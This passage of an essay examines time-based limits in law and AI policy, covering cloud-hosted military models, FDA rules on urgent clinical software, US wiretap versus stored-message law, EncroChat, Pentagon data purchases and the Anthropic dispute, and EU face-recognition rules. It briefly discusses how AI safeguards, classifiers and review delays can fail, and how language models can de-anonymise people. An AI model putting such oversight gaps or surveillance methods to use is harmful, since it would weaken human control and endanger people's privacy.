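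Keeping the model in the cloud rules out only the first design, so Anthropic is right that distance alone doesn't keep a model out of the decision to kill. OpenAI is also right that a cloud model would be a poor choice for steering a drone where the enemy jams radio signals.

Running the model in the cloud also lets OpenAI control the safeguards. It can check requests with automatic classifiers, update those classifiers and refuse requests that break its rules. It can't do this as reliably for a copy of the model on a captured or disconnected drone. The classifiers could still miss a forbidden request, since a request to rank ten vehicles by importance might look like ordinary analysis.

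Besides relying on cloud deployment as a safeguard, OpenAI has staff with security clearances take part in the work. Its contract also bars the military from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control, but this clause doesn't itself require a person to approve every attack. OpenAI says the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand now, so a later change wouldn't loosen the limits.

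Drone makers also have practical reasons to keep a person involved. Ukrainian companies interviewed for an Air Force Times article leave the final strike to a person. One interviewee said automatic targeting captures less than half the targets because the rest are camouflaged. This practice fits the fourth design, but it reflects the limits of current software, so companies may decide differently if recognition improves.

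Neither side's position on autonomous weapons would have prevented the strike in Minab. Officials say Maven recommends targets and a commander decides, which would make this the fourth design with a missile instead of a drone. According to ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the directive, thinks the greater danger is that generals will trust their dashboards too much. Restricting where the model runs does not address that danger.

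### When a doctor has no time to check

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which oversees medical devices, including some software, has a rule for advice that people must act on quickly. Since 2016, US law has exempted some software that advises health professionals from this oversight. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria a program must meet to qualify. It can't analyse medical images or signals such as heart traces. It must also work with medical information, support a professional's decision, and let that professional independently review the basis for its recommendation.

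Urgent advice fails the fourth criterion because, according to the FDA (2026), a professional facing a critical, time-sensitive decision "is unlikely to have sufficient time" to review the basis for a recommendation. The FDA also warns that *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion, can lead a doctor to follow bad advice, or to miss something because the software didn't mention it. It expects the bias to increase in urgent situations, when people have less time to consider other information.

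The FDA revised the guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued it on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation", but Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) concludes that it keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. The revision still gives urgent advice special treatment. Under the 2022 version, urgent software automatically failed the third criterion. The revision removes most of that language and considers urgency under the fourth criterion instead, according to National Law Review.

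The FDA no longer intends to enforce device requirements for some programs that give a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other criteria. Its examples show that this exception does not cover urgent advice.

| The FDA doesn't intend to enforce device rules | The FDA still oversees the software as a device |
|---|---|
| Predicting a patient's future risk of heart problems | Predicting the risk in the next 24 hours |
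| Recommending care for chronic low back pain | Recommending care for acute back pain after an injury |
| Estimating the risk of death 90 days and a year after a lung transplant | Predicting death during surgery or the hospital stay from near real-time measurements, to guide immediate care |

The FDA allows software to give urgent advice, which can save lives. But it requires more scrutiny of the software before hospitals use it, because the person using it can't check the advice in time. The guidance isn't legally binding, and it rests on the FDA's reasoning about time pressure, not on a measured point at which review stops working.

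A military that followed the same principle would have to show that its software's recommendations were good enough for officers to act on with little review. The published figures for Maven are old but discouraging. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that, according to Pentagon data, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time and less than 30% of the time in conditions such as bad weather, compared with 84% overall for human analysts. These figures measure object recognition in images, not the share of Maven's recommended targets that are wrong, but they suggest that analysts could correct many of its errors if they had time to look.

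The FDA also recommends that software alert users to missing, corrupted or unexpected data, so they can judge how far to trust the result. Maven could show the date of the newest evidence for each target next to its recommendation. But according to CNN's sources, commanders had warnings about old data and went ahead anyway, so showing the date might not be enough without a rule that stops the strike.

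Many military targets are less urgent than a heart attack. A missile launcher may drive away within minutes, so the loss from waiting, k in the earlier formula for the best hold, is high. A building doesn't move, so staff can check it before a war begins without delaying the first strike. The military could therefore reserve rapid approval for mobile targets and require recent, independent evidence for every fixed one. In Minab, staff would have had to check at some point in the decade before the attack what the building was used for.

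## How did surveillance law's line between stored and live messages wear away?

The line wore away because companies began to keep nearly everything people send, and messages now reach storage within minutes or less. In 2021, New Jersey police asked Facebook for the contents of two accounts every 15 minutes for the next 30 days. They argued that they didn't need a wiretap order because each message would already be in storage when Facebook passed it on. The New Jersey Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Facebook, Inc. v. State* (2023), but an English court had accepted a similar one two years earlier.

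Surveillance does harm through what someone learns, and a private message is just as private 15 minutes after it is sent. But American law made protection depend largely on timing, for reasons that were sound when the rules began.

### Two months of listening

Telephone companies didn't record calls, so police who wanted to know what a suspect said had to listen live. In *Berger v. New York* (1967), the US Supreme Court struck down a state law that allowed two months of eavesdropping if police had reasonable grounds to expect evidence of a crime. The Court said that eavesdropping for that long was equivalent to "a series of intrusions, searches, and seizures" resting on a single justification. Officers with an ordinary warrant search one place and take what the warrant describes, but a hidden microphone picks up everyone in the room, including people unconnected to the crime.

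The New York law had other faults. Police didn't have to name a particular offence, describe the conversations they wanted, stop listening once they had heard them, or tell the target afterwards.

Congress responded with the Wiretap Act of 1968. For an ordinary search, police need *probable cause*, which means good reason to believe that they will find evidence of a crime in a particular place. For a wiretap order, they must also explain why ordinary methods have failed, would probably fail or are too dangerous, and they must try not to collect irrelevant conversations, a duty called *minimization*. For example, an agent might stop listening when a suspect talks to his mother about her health.

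### Email and the 1986 law

The Wiretap Act protected only communications that contained a human voice. In the first federal computer crime case, a hacker objected that investigators had monitored him on the network he had broken into, and in 1978 an appeals court ruled that the Act didn't cover computer data. Email raised a second problem because it could be read without tapping a line. It travelled over telephone lines to a central computer and stayed there until the recipient collected it, and anyone with access to that computer could read it.

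Congress dealt with both problems in the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986. One part extended the Wiretap Act to the *interception* of electronic messages. Interception means acquiring their contents, and most courts have taken this to mean acquiring them during transmission. Another part, the Stored Communications Act, covers *stored access*, in which the government obtains messages or records that a provider already holds.

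| | Wiretap order | Warrant for stored messages |
|---|---|---|
| What police must show | Probable cause, and why ordinary methods won't do | Probable cause |
| Which crimes qualify | Listed serious offences | Any |
| Period covered | Up to 30 days, with possible extensions | As far back as the provider's records go |
| Irrelevant messages | Police must try to avoid them | Police may read them |
| Progress reports to a judge | The judge may require them | No equivalent |

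Some stored messages had even less protection. The 1986 law required a warrant for unopened email up to 180 days old, but let the government get older or opened email under a lower standard. In 2010 a federal appeals court held that the Constitution requires a warrant for the contents of email of any age.

Law professor Orin Kerr's *The Next Generation Communications Privacy Act* describes the rules for stored records as an on-off switch. Once police qualify for any record of a given kind, they can get every such record in the account. In 1986 an account usually held very little, because storage was expensive and email services typically deleted a message from their computers after the user downloaded it. A live tap threatened privacy more than a search of storage because it could catch every message, including those the service would later delete.

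### What counted as an interception

The Wiretap Act defines "intercept" as acquiring the contents of a communication with a device, without mentioning timing. The requirement that an interception happen at the same time as the communication comes from *United States v. Turk* (1976). An officer had played two cassette tapes that police found in a car, and a federal appeals court held that playing a tape later didn't count as interception. After 1986, other courts assumed that Congress had meant to keep this reading.

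*Steve Jackson Games v. U.S. Secret Service* (1994) applied the distinction between stored and live messages to email. Secret Service agents had seized a computer that ran an electronic bulletin board for a game publisher and its customers, and had read 162 private emails on it that the recipients hadn't yet read. The appeals court held that this wasn't an interception, because the emails were in storage. The agents had still violated the Stored Communications Act, and the publisher could recover damages under it, but the stricter law on interception didn't apply.

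*Konop v. Hawaiian Airlines* (2002) involved a pilot who ran a password-protected website. Someone from the airline got in and read the posts. The court relied on a dictionary that defined "intercept" as stopping or seizing something "in progress or course before arrival". The posts had already arrived, so the airline hadn't intercepted them.

Under this reading, if an email takes two seconds to arrive and then stays on a server for a year, the stricter rules protect it for only those two seconds. The loss of protection was small when the server deleted the message the same evening.

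### Storage at five cents a gigabyte

In 2014 Kerr argued that cheap storage had overturned the assumptions of the 1986 law. Storing a gigabyte cost about $85,000 in 1984 and about five cents in 2011. The storage limit on free email accounts grew from about two megabytes in the late 1990s to 15 gigabytes in 2013, roughly 7,500 times as much, and a typical Gmail user had more than 17,000 stored emails.

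When a provider keeps everything, a search of its records can reveal more than a live tap, because the search can go back to the day the user opened the account. If someone writes at a steady rate and has kept five years of messages, the archive holds about 60 times as many as a 30-day tap would collect.

The archive may also hold things the user never meant to keep. In 2009 Boston police released the Facebook records of Philip Markoff, a murder suspect. The 72 pages included pictures and friends he had deleted, and a log of every page he had visited on the site and every link he had clicked. A tap on his messages would have captured almost none of this.

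Kerr also counted how often investigators used each method. In 2012 federal investigators obtained 633 wiretap orders, but only three were specifically for electronic communications, a category that also includes pagers and fax machines. In the second half of that year alone, investigators obtained 1,896 search warrants for Google accounts, mostly for the contents of email.

The comparison is uneven because the Google figure includes state investigators and the wiretap figure doesn't. But even if federal investigators obtained only one in ten of those warrants, that would be about 190 in six months from a single company. Kerr gives two further reasons for the gap: encryption had made live internet taps harder while providers often kept readable copies, and a warrant for stored messages was much easier to get. So the figures show which method investigators preferred, but not how much the richness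 of the archives contributed to that preference. The Markoff file is better evidence of that.

Demand for stored data kept growing. A *geofence warrant* requires a company to identify the phones that were near a given place at a given time. Google received its first in 2016, 982 in 2018 and more than 11,000 in 2020, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026). The 2020 figure is nearly three times the roughly 4,000 warrants of all kinds that Kerr estimated for Google accounts in 2012. A geofence warrant can also cover many people, most of whom the police have no reason to suspect.

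### Messages that pause on the way

An email passes through several computers on its way to the recipient, and each stores it briefly before sending it on. If any moment in storage ended the Wiretap Act's protection, someone could copy every email in transit without "intercepting" any of them under the Act.

That was nearly the result in *United States v. Councilman*. Bradford Councilman was an executive at a company that listed rare books and provided email accounts to book dealers. Prosecutors said the company's software had copied incoming messages from Amazon, a competitor, before the dealers could read them. In 2004 an appeals panel ruled two to one that this wasn't an interception, because the software had copied the messages while they were in a computer's temporary storage.

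The full court reheard the case in 2005 and reversed that ruling. It held that a message stored briefly as part of being sent still counts as an electronic communication, so a message can be in storage and in transit at once. The judges declined to decide whether an interception must always happen during transmission.

In *United States v. Szymuszkiewicz* (2010), an employee had secretly set his supervisor's email account to forward every incoming message to him. He argued that prosecutors had charged him under the wrong law because each message reached the supervisor's inbox before the server forwarded a copy. The server sent the copies within a second. The court called that delay "no more than an eyeblink" and upheld the use of the Wiretap Act.

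Both courts reached a sensible result. Access after a second evidently counts as live and access after a year doesn't, but neither court settled how long the delay has to be before live access becomes stored access. In 2016 another appeals court said that the Act covers "near real-time monitoring", which leaves the same question open.

### Every 15 minutes for 30 days

Two New Jersey investigations tested the line between stored and live messages. In March 2021, the state police were investigating one Facebook user for drug offences, and a county sheriff's office was investigating another for gang and drug offences. Each agency obtained the state's equivalent of a search warrant. The warrants covered several months of old messages, which Facebook handed over, and everything the users would write, receive or upload over the next 30 days.

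Facebook's systems had to store messages briefly before the company could pass them on, so it could supply new material only about every 15 minutes, which would come to 2,880 deliveries per account over 30 days. The warrants described this as "real time" access, but the state argued in court that it was asking only for stored messages. Two trial judges refused to allow the access. An appeals court allowed it because the messages would no longer be "in flight" when Facebook disclosed them, but cut the period to ten days.

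In June 2023 the New Jersey Supreme Court unanimously sided with Facebook. It first considered whether the law on stored messages covers messages that don't exist yet. The federal version refers to a communication that "is" or "has been" in electronic storage, not one that will be. The state cited a general federal rule that the present tense in a law includes the future unless the context indicates otherwise, but the judges found that the context did indicate otherwise. The federal laws on wiretaps and on recording dialled numbers, which cover future communications, set time limits and provide for renewals. The law on stored messages does neither, which suggests that Congress never meant it for continuing surveillance.

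The judges then asked whether the wiretap law applied. The state relied on the line of cases that began with *Turk*, but those cases all concerned old material, such as tapes, saved emails and past posts, rather than new messages collected as they came in. The judges also found the consequences of the state's position unacceptable. Police can't get messages from Facebook any sooner with a wiretap order than with an ordinary warrant, so they would never have a reason to apply for the order. And if faster technology removed the 15-minute delay, police could ask Facebook to wait a few minutes while the messages went into storage.

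Finally, the judges turned to the state constitution, which requires greater protection against greater intrusions. The warrants didn't require minimization or limit content, so they covered messages to a spouse, doctor, lawyer or priest. The judges called the request "the functional equivalent of a wiretap". Everyone in the case agreed that the wiretap law would apply if Facebook could hand over messages instantly, and the judges saw the same privacy interest in identical messages handed over a few minutes later.

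The state also compared its request to an *anticipatory warrant*, which lets police search once an expected event happens, such as the delivery of drugs to a house. The judges replied that the warrants in this case didn't depend on any such event, since the police had claimed probable cause from the start.

The 15-minute delay could have protected the users only if someone had used it, for instance to remove messages to a lawyer before the police saw them, but nobody was assigned to do this. The users couldn't object either, because the warrants barred Facebook from revealing the investigation, in one case for 180 days and in the other until a court ruled otherwise. Delaying an AI agent's actions likewise gives no protection if nobody reviews them before they go ahead.

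New Jersey police now need a wiretap order for this kind of access. The order lasts up to 20 days and can be extended twice, for ten days each time. The ruling binds only New Jersey and rests partly on the state's constitution. The judges knew of no other state where police had asked Facebook for future messages without a wiretap order.

Under the ruling, police could still wait until day 31, ask for an ordinary warrant covering the previous 30 days, and get the same messages, apart from any that Facebook no longer had. They would lose the chance to act on a message in time, such as one arranging a drug delivery for that evening. But the users would have no more privacy than if the police had read everything as it arrived, which is Kerr's point about archives.

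### Location records that go back in time

For location data, the US Supreme Court has come close to reversing the old order. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), police investigating a string of robberies had obtained phone company records without a warrant, showing which cell sites a suspect's phone had connected to. The government argued that people give up their privacy in information they share with a company, as the Court had held in the 1970s for bank records and dialled telephone numbers. The Court refused to extend that rule to records of someone's movements, and held that obtaining seven days of them was a search under the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches.

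The Court protected stored phone location records partly because they existed before anyone was a suspect. Police who put a tracking device on a car have to decide in advance whom to follow, but with phone records they can choose a person afterwards and look up where that person has been. The Court didn't decide how the Constitution applies to live tracking through cell sites, so stored records got clear protection first.

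*Chatrie* extended this to much shorter periods. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, of $195,000. A camera showed him apparently talking on a phone. Police got a geofence warrant that required Google to search its Location History, a record of users' movements, in three steps:

1. Google supplied data without names for every phone within 150 metres of the credit union in the hour around the robbery. There were 19.
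2. Police narrowed the list to nine, and Google supplied two hours of movements for each, including places outside the circle.
3. Police narrowed it again to three, and Google gave their names. One was Okello Chatrie, whom prosecutors charged with the robbery.

| | *Carpenter* | *Chatrie* |
|---|---|---|
| Who kept the records | A phone company | Google |
| Precision | An area of one-eighth to four square miles | About 20 metres, with an estimate of the floor |
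| Average records a day | 101 | 720 |
| Period at issue | Seven days | Two hours |

On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the government's argument that two hours of movements reveal too little to count as a search. Two hours can include a visit to a psychiatrist, a defence lawyer or a political rally, and the data at the second step did show trips to private homes, a school and a hospital. The majority also wrote that a short period doesn't limit the government much when it can pick the hours in hindsight from a database of everyone's movements.

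The majority also doubted that a time limit could work. If police could look at six hours of data without a warrant, they might request 6 a.m. to noon and then 12:30 to 6:30 p.m. The New Jersey judges had the same worry about a 15-minute delay. Any threshold based on time gives people a reason to split or delay their requests to avoid the stricter rule.

In 1983 the Court held that police did not conduct a search when they used a live radio beeper to follow a car on public roads. So live tracking can now receive less protection than two hours of old phone location records, because the records can reveal more. The beeper tracked one car that officers were already following, while Location History covered more than 500 million people.

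Chatrie may still lose. The Court left it to a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid at each step, and whether prosecutors can use the evidence anyway because the police relied on the warrant in good faith.

Google has since made the question less urgent for its users. In July 2025 it moved Location History from its servers to users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants for that data. This protection doesn't depend on a legal rule about live or stored access, because Google no longer holds an archive for the police to search.

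### EncroChat

An English case about the line between stored and live messages turned out differently. EncroChat sold encrypted phones that police said criminals used heavily. In April 2020, French police installed malware on the phones. It first copied the messages already on each phone, then kept copying new ones for more than two months. The French shared the copied messages with British police.

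In the United States, stored messages are easier to obtain than live ones. British prosecutors wanted the messages to count as stored because they generally can't use a message as evidence if the authorities intercepted it during transmission, but can use one taken from storage under the right kind of warrant. The defendants therefore argued that the malware had intercepted the messages in transmission, since it copied them as people used the phones.

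In *R v A, B, D and C* (2021), the Court of Appeal ruled that the messages were stored. The malware had taken readable copies from the phone's memory, while only an encrypted version travelled over the network. The judges compared this to a letter, which is written, put in an envelope and stamped before its transmission begins at the post box.

The argument that failed in New Jersey therefore succeeded in England, even though the collection there was in some ways closer to live. British judges were applying a different statute, under which the test was where a message was when it was copied, and police needed a warrant either way. But the result shows that messages can count as "stored" even when police are collecting each new conversation as it happens, as they were for anyone using such a phone during those weeks.

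### Buying the records

American limits on access to stored data apply when the government compels a company to hand it over. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, from July 2026, explains that agencies don't think *Carpenter* applies when they buy the data instead. *Data brokers* are companies that collect and sell personal information, including records of people's movements, browsing and purchases.

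The Pentagon has acknowledged that it buys such data but hasn't revealed how much. In 2020 Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. Several branches of the military have reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day and sometimes includes the contents of messages. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence warned in a 2022 report, quoted in The Spokesman-Review, that purchased data can reveal "sensitive and intimate information".

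In early 2026 the question became whether AI should analyse this data. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to replace these limits with permission for any lawful use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). He wrote that the government can legally buy detailed records of Americans without a warrant, and that AI can combine "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a complete picture of anyone's life.

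The next day, according to The Atlantic, Anthropic learned that the Pentagon still wanted to analyse bulk data about Americans, which could include their questions to chatbots, search histories, movements and card payments. The talks ended that day. The New York Times reported that Anthropic had been willing to let the National Security Agency use Claude on classified material collected under the foreign intelligence surveillance law, but wanted a binding promise that the Pentagon wouldn't use Claude on unclassified commercial data.

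Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell said the department had "no interest" in using AI for the mass surveillance of Americans that Anthropic feared, and called such surveillance illegal, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But the Pentagon doesn't count buying commercial data as mass domestic surveillance, as Just Security points out. Parnell's denial is therefore compatible with the analysis that Anthropic refused to allow. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, for "lawful operational use" of their AI on its classified networks.

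The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk and cancelled its contracts. Anthropic sued, and a federal appeals court ruled for the government on 25 September (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found that the Secretary had stayed within his legal authority, and one judge dissented (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November. The case is about whether the Pentagon may exclude a supplier, so it is unlikely to settle whether the government may use AI on purchased records.

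The disputed use was offline analysis, because the model would only read existing records and report on them. Putting a hold on the model's actions or limiting it to review would not have met Anthropic's objection. Neither would running it in the cloud, which was the compromise the two sides had discussed for weapons.

AI matters here because it removes the need for a person to read stored messages. Cheap storage preserved the messages, but until recently the work of reading them protected people, because few were worth the effort. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to monitor civil rights groups, anti-war protesters and others, and kept files on at least 100,000 Americans, or about one agent for every 67 files. Reading the 17,000 emails in Kerr's typical Gmail account at 30 seconds each would take one person about 142 hours.

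Language models can also find things that older software missed. Earlier systems mostly linked records that shared a name or telephone number. In recent studies, models have matched anonymous accounts to people's LinkedIn profiles and inferred political views from text that didn't state them. An analyst could ask a model which people in a database are likely to attend a protest, without starting from a suspect.

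Many of the answers would be wrong. Suppose a database covers a million people, 1,000 of whom plan to attend a protest, and a model classifies 95% of each group correctly. The model would name 950 of the 1,000, along with 49,950 people with no such plans, so fewer than one in fifty of the names would be right. Careful checking could remove many of the wrong names before anyone acted on them, but it would not protect the 950, because the harm to them comes from the government having an accurate list.

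Congress has considered closing this gap. The Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act would stop federal agencies from buying certain sensitive data they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in 2024 with support from both parties, but the Senate didn't take it up. A similar bill is still pending.

### What live access still adds

People have good reasons to defend the line between stored and live messages, and courts have repaired it several times. The full court in *Councilman* brought messages in brief storage back under the Wiretap Act, *Szymuszkiewicz* applied the Act to copies made within a second, and a New Jersey court extended wiretap protection to messages collected with a 15-minute delay. In each case the judges looked at how the surveillance worked in practice, not just at whether a message was technically in storage. A rule that courts can adapt like this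 may be more useful than a new one whose weaknesses nobody has found yet.

Live access also exposes conversations that haven't happened yet. Police who ask to search an archive can often tell the judge roughly what they expect to find, because the messages already exist. But when a judge approves 30 days of future access, nobody knows what the target will say or who will write to them. If a friend messages the target about an illness on day 12, police can read it even though the friend was not part of the evidence when the judge approved the order. The Supreme Court raised this objection in *Berger*, and cheap storage hasn't weakened it.

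Police can also act on what they learn from live messages, by arriving at a meeting as it begins or arresting someone before a crime. This makes live access more valuable to investigators, and more dangerous if a government uses it against its critics. Last year's messages can reveal who organised a protest, but police need current ones to stop the next protest an hour before it starts.

Lines based on time are also easy for officials to apply. A police officer can tell whether a request concerns last month or next month, but will find it harder to predict how much a set of records will reveal. This ease may be why legislators keep drawing such lines, as the European Union has between live and recorded face recognition.

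These arguments support strict rules for live access, but not weak rules for archives. Kerr proposed requiring a warrant for all contents, live or stored, and applying minimization to both. Investigators who obtained five years of email would then face limits on what they could read, as they already do when they wiretap a phone. A single standard could still be too low for future messages, since *Berger* requires special safeguards for continuing surveillance. Lawmakers could avoid that by keeping the wiretap rules and adding minimization to stored access. The New Jersey judges took a small step in this direction when they told the state, in a footnote, not to review or rely on privileged messages, such as those to a lawyer, in the old records that Facebook had already handed over.

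## Have limits to recorded images held for face recognition and police cameras?

Limiting police to recorded images has a poor track record. New Orleans police received live face-recognition alerts after the city council restricted them to searching still images. Baltimore barred live tracking from its surveillance planes, but a federal court still ruled against the programme because its recordings revealed so much. Edmonton tested face-recognition body cameras in 2025 without sending officers any alerts, but the test was a step towards warning them about dangerous people nearby. The European Union has written the most detailed limit of this kind, but the half that governs recorded images doesn't apply until December 2027.

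### Where the EU drew the line

The EU's AI Act regulates *remote biometric identification*, the use of AI to identify people without their active involvement, usually at a distance, by comparing their faces, voices or other traits with a database. Unlocking a phone with your face doesn't count, because the phone only checks whether you are who you claim to be.

The European Commission's *Recital 17*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's rules, distinguishes *real-time* from *post* identification. A real-time system captures a face, compares it with the database and identifies the person without a significant delay. A post system makes the comparison after a significant delay, using images already recorded. The recital adds that nobody should be able to evade the real-time rules "by providing for minor delays", so police can't hold every picture for a minute and call the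 search retrospective. The New Jersey judges had a similar concern in the case about 15-minute Facebook requests.

The Act doesn't specify how long a delay must be to count as significant. *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, a draft from February 2025, suggests that a delay is significant at least when the person has probably left the place where the camera recorded them. A system that checks everyone entering a concert is doing real-time identification, while police who search the entrance footage after the concert because of an incident inside are doing post identification. An officer who secretly photographs someone with a phone and immediately searches a database may also fall under the real-time rules.

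A group of rights organisations wanted a fixed minimum of 24 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Rights groups urge priority to human rights in AI Act implementation*. The two tests can produce different results for the same search.

| Search | Commission's test | 24-hour minimum |
|---|---|---|
| A face at a metro entrance, searched ten minutes later | Probably post, because the passenger has left | Real-time |
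| A face at a four-hour march, searched one hour later | Probably real-time, because the marcher is still there | Real-time |
| A face at a concert, searched two days later | Post | Post |

The metro example shows a weakness in the Commission's test. A passenger who has left the entrance may still be on a train, and police could be waiting at the next station. The 24-hour minimum would prevent that, but it would also delay an ordinary search for a robber by a day unless one of the exceptions for real-time use applied.

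### Two sets of rules

The Act bans police from using real-time identification in places open to the public, with three exceptions. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to respond to an imminent threat to someone's life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. Each exception applies only in countries that have passed their own law allowing it.

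Biometric identification from recorded images is legal, but the EU AI Act classifies it as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the conditions for police who use it to search for a suspect or convicted person.

| | Real-time identification | Post identification |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Banned in public places, with three exceptions | Allowed as high-risk |
| Crimes for which police may seek a suspect | Listed crimes with a maximum sentence of at least four years | Any specific criminal offence |
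| Permission from a judge or similar authority | Before use; in an emergency, police must ask within 24 hours | Before use or within 48 hours, with no need for an emergency |
| First identification of an unknown suspect | No exemption from permission | No permission needed if objective facts link the person to the crime |
| Date the rules apply | 2 February 2025 | 2 December 2027 |

The exemption for first identifications could cover much of what detectives want from face recognition. When a camera records a burglar, police first want to know who it is, and they can find out without asking a judge. They need permission to search other recordings for a suspect they already know.

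Article 26 sets some firm limits. Police may never use post identification in an untargeted way, without any link to a crime, a criminal proceeding, a threat of a crime or a missing person. They can't make a decision that has harmful legal effects for someone based on a match alone. If a judge refuses permission, police must stop at once and delete the personal data linked to the search. They must also document each use and report on these uses every year.

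Before using real-time identification, police must also assess its effect on fundamental rights, and two trained people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. But Alice Giannini and Sarah Tas point out in Verfassungsblog's *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification* (2024) that none of the 16 listed types of crime has a common European definition. The same live search could therefore be legal in one country and illegal in another.

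### Is looking back milder?

The European Commission's *Recital 32* gives several reasons for treating live use as especially intrusive. It can affect the private lives of a large part of the population, make people feel they are constantly watched and discourage them from attending protests. Errors can also fall more heavily on people of a particular age, sex or ethnic background. Only one reason is directly about speed, namely that live use has an immediate impact and leaves little chance for "further checks or corrections".

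That reason is sound for mistaken matches. An officer alerted to a man walking past has seconds to decide whether to stop him. A detective with a week-old recording can look at other photographs and find out where the man was when it was made, although, as with any delay, this helps only if the detective checks.

Having time to check a match doesn't protect someone the system has identified correctly, such as a protester on an accurate list. Most of the recital's other reasons also apply to recordings. Giannini and Tas argue that fear of being identified, even months after a public event, can affect people's willingness to speak and assemble.

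They also suggest that retrospective identification could be more intrusive than live identification, because it draws on more data and allows more time to process it. If a camera keeps footage for 30 days, police can search 720 hours of it and choose afterwards whom to look for. A live search finds only people who pass the camera after police have put them on a watchlist. This resembles Kerr's argument about stored email. Rights groups have therefore called for a full ban on retrospective identification, by companies as well as public bodies.

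In 2023, the legal scholar Asress Gikay argued against a complete ban on live face recognition by police. He favoured regulating it incrementally, so that lawmakers could respond to particular risks as they learned more about them. A complete ban would remove the exception for missing people. A live search can find a missing child who is still in the station, while a search the next day can show only that the child had been there.

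The AI Act kept exceptions, which puts it closer to Gikay's position than to that of the groups that wanted both kinds banned. But exceptions require cameras and databases that police can also use for other purposes. The Commission's guidelines acknowledge that the same devices are increasingly used for both live and post identification, so the difference between them is timing. A country that installs a system to find missing children has most of what it needs to identify protesters, and has to rely on rules to prevent that use.

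Live use is still worse in one respect, because police can act before an event is over, as they can when they read messages live. But when police only want to know who was there, it is hard to see why they should need less permission to use a recording than a live feed.

### A ban in force and safeguards on hold

The ban on live use took effect in February 2025. The rules for high-risk systems, including those for post identification, were due 18 months later, in August 2026, but in July 2026 the EU published amendments that postponed them. According to Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the rules for biometric and other systems in the same legal category now apply from 2 December 2027, 34 months after the ban took effect.

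According to the amending law, published on EUR-Lex, the delay came about because technical standards were late and countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. These reasons had little to do with face recognition, but the delay means that police aren't yet bound by the AI Act's 48-hour deadline, its annual reporting requirement or its rule against untargeted searches of recordings.

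Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules* gives 2 August 2030 as the deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities. It also describes a grace period for systems already on the market, which lasts as long as their design doesn't change significantly. A police force that already has a face-search system by December 2027 may therefore have until 2030 to make it comply.

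In the meantime, the EU's directive on police data allows biometric identification only where it is strictly necessary and national law authorises it. But Giannini and Tas note that countries such as Italy and the Netherlands had copied this provision into national law without adding specific rules, and that European data protection authorities consider such copies too vague to justify using biometric data. For now, the Act's protection therefore depends almost entirely on whether a search counts as real-time. That question arose in Hungary within weeks of the ban taking effect.

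### Hungary's banned marches

In March 2025 the Hungarian parliament let police ban gatherings that "promote" homosexuality, including Pride marches, and made attending a banned gathering a petty offence with a fine of up to €500. It also let police use face recognition for all petty offences, when previously they could use it only for those punishable by detention. The changes took effect on 15 April.

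EDRi's *Legal analysis* sets out how the search works. EDRi is a network of digital rights groups.

1. Police connect directly to the national face-recognition system and send it a still image, which can come from their own video of a demonstration.
2. The system turns the face into a numerical template and compares it with templates made from government photographs, including those on identity cards, passports and driving licences.
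3. It returns codes for the five closest matches.
4. Police decide which match may be the suspect and request the corresponding photographs.

In the standard procedure, by contrast, two experts must independently agree on a match. The automatic version leaves that judgment to the police. Most of the five candidates will usually be the wrong people, unless the register holds several photographs of the right person.

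Whether this is real-time identification depends on when police send the image. Euronews (2025) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that legality would depend on whether police used the software live or after the event. EDRi argues that the system is effectively live because, as far as it could tell, police can open a case on the spot and connect to the system during the march, and nothing in the law makes them wait until people have gone home. Using still images offers no protection if police can submit them a minute after they are taken.

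One good objection to EDRi's argument is that the Act bans a use, not a capability, and a law that permits quick searches doesn't show that police made any. EDRi acknowledged that parts of its account were assumptions and filed a request for information to confirm them. Háttér Society, Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025) reports that Hungarian authorities refused to reveal the software's type, speed, capacity or accuracy. Police said they kept no statistics on wrongful identifications. Without knowing when an image was captured and when it was searched, outsiders can't tell whether the search counts as live or retrospective.

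The ban applies to policing of crimes and threats to public security, so EDRi also had to show that it covers petty offences. EDRi argues that European courts treat offences like attending a banned march as criminal, whatever national law calls them. That would bring live searches under the ban, and a €500 fine is far below the threshold for the serious-crime exception. But the same argument could help police who search recordings afterwards. If attending a banned march is a criminal offence, then by banning a march a government could give every marcher the link to a crime that Article 26 requires.

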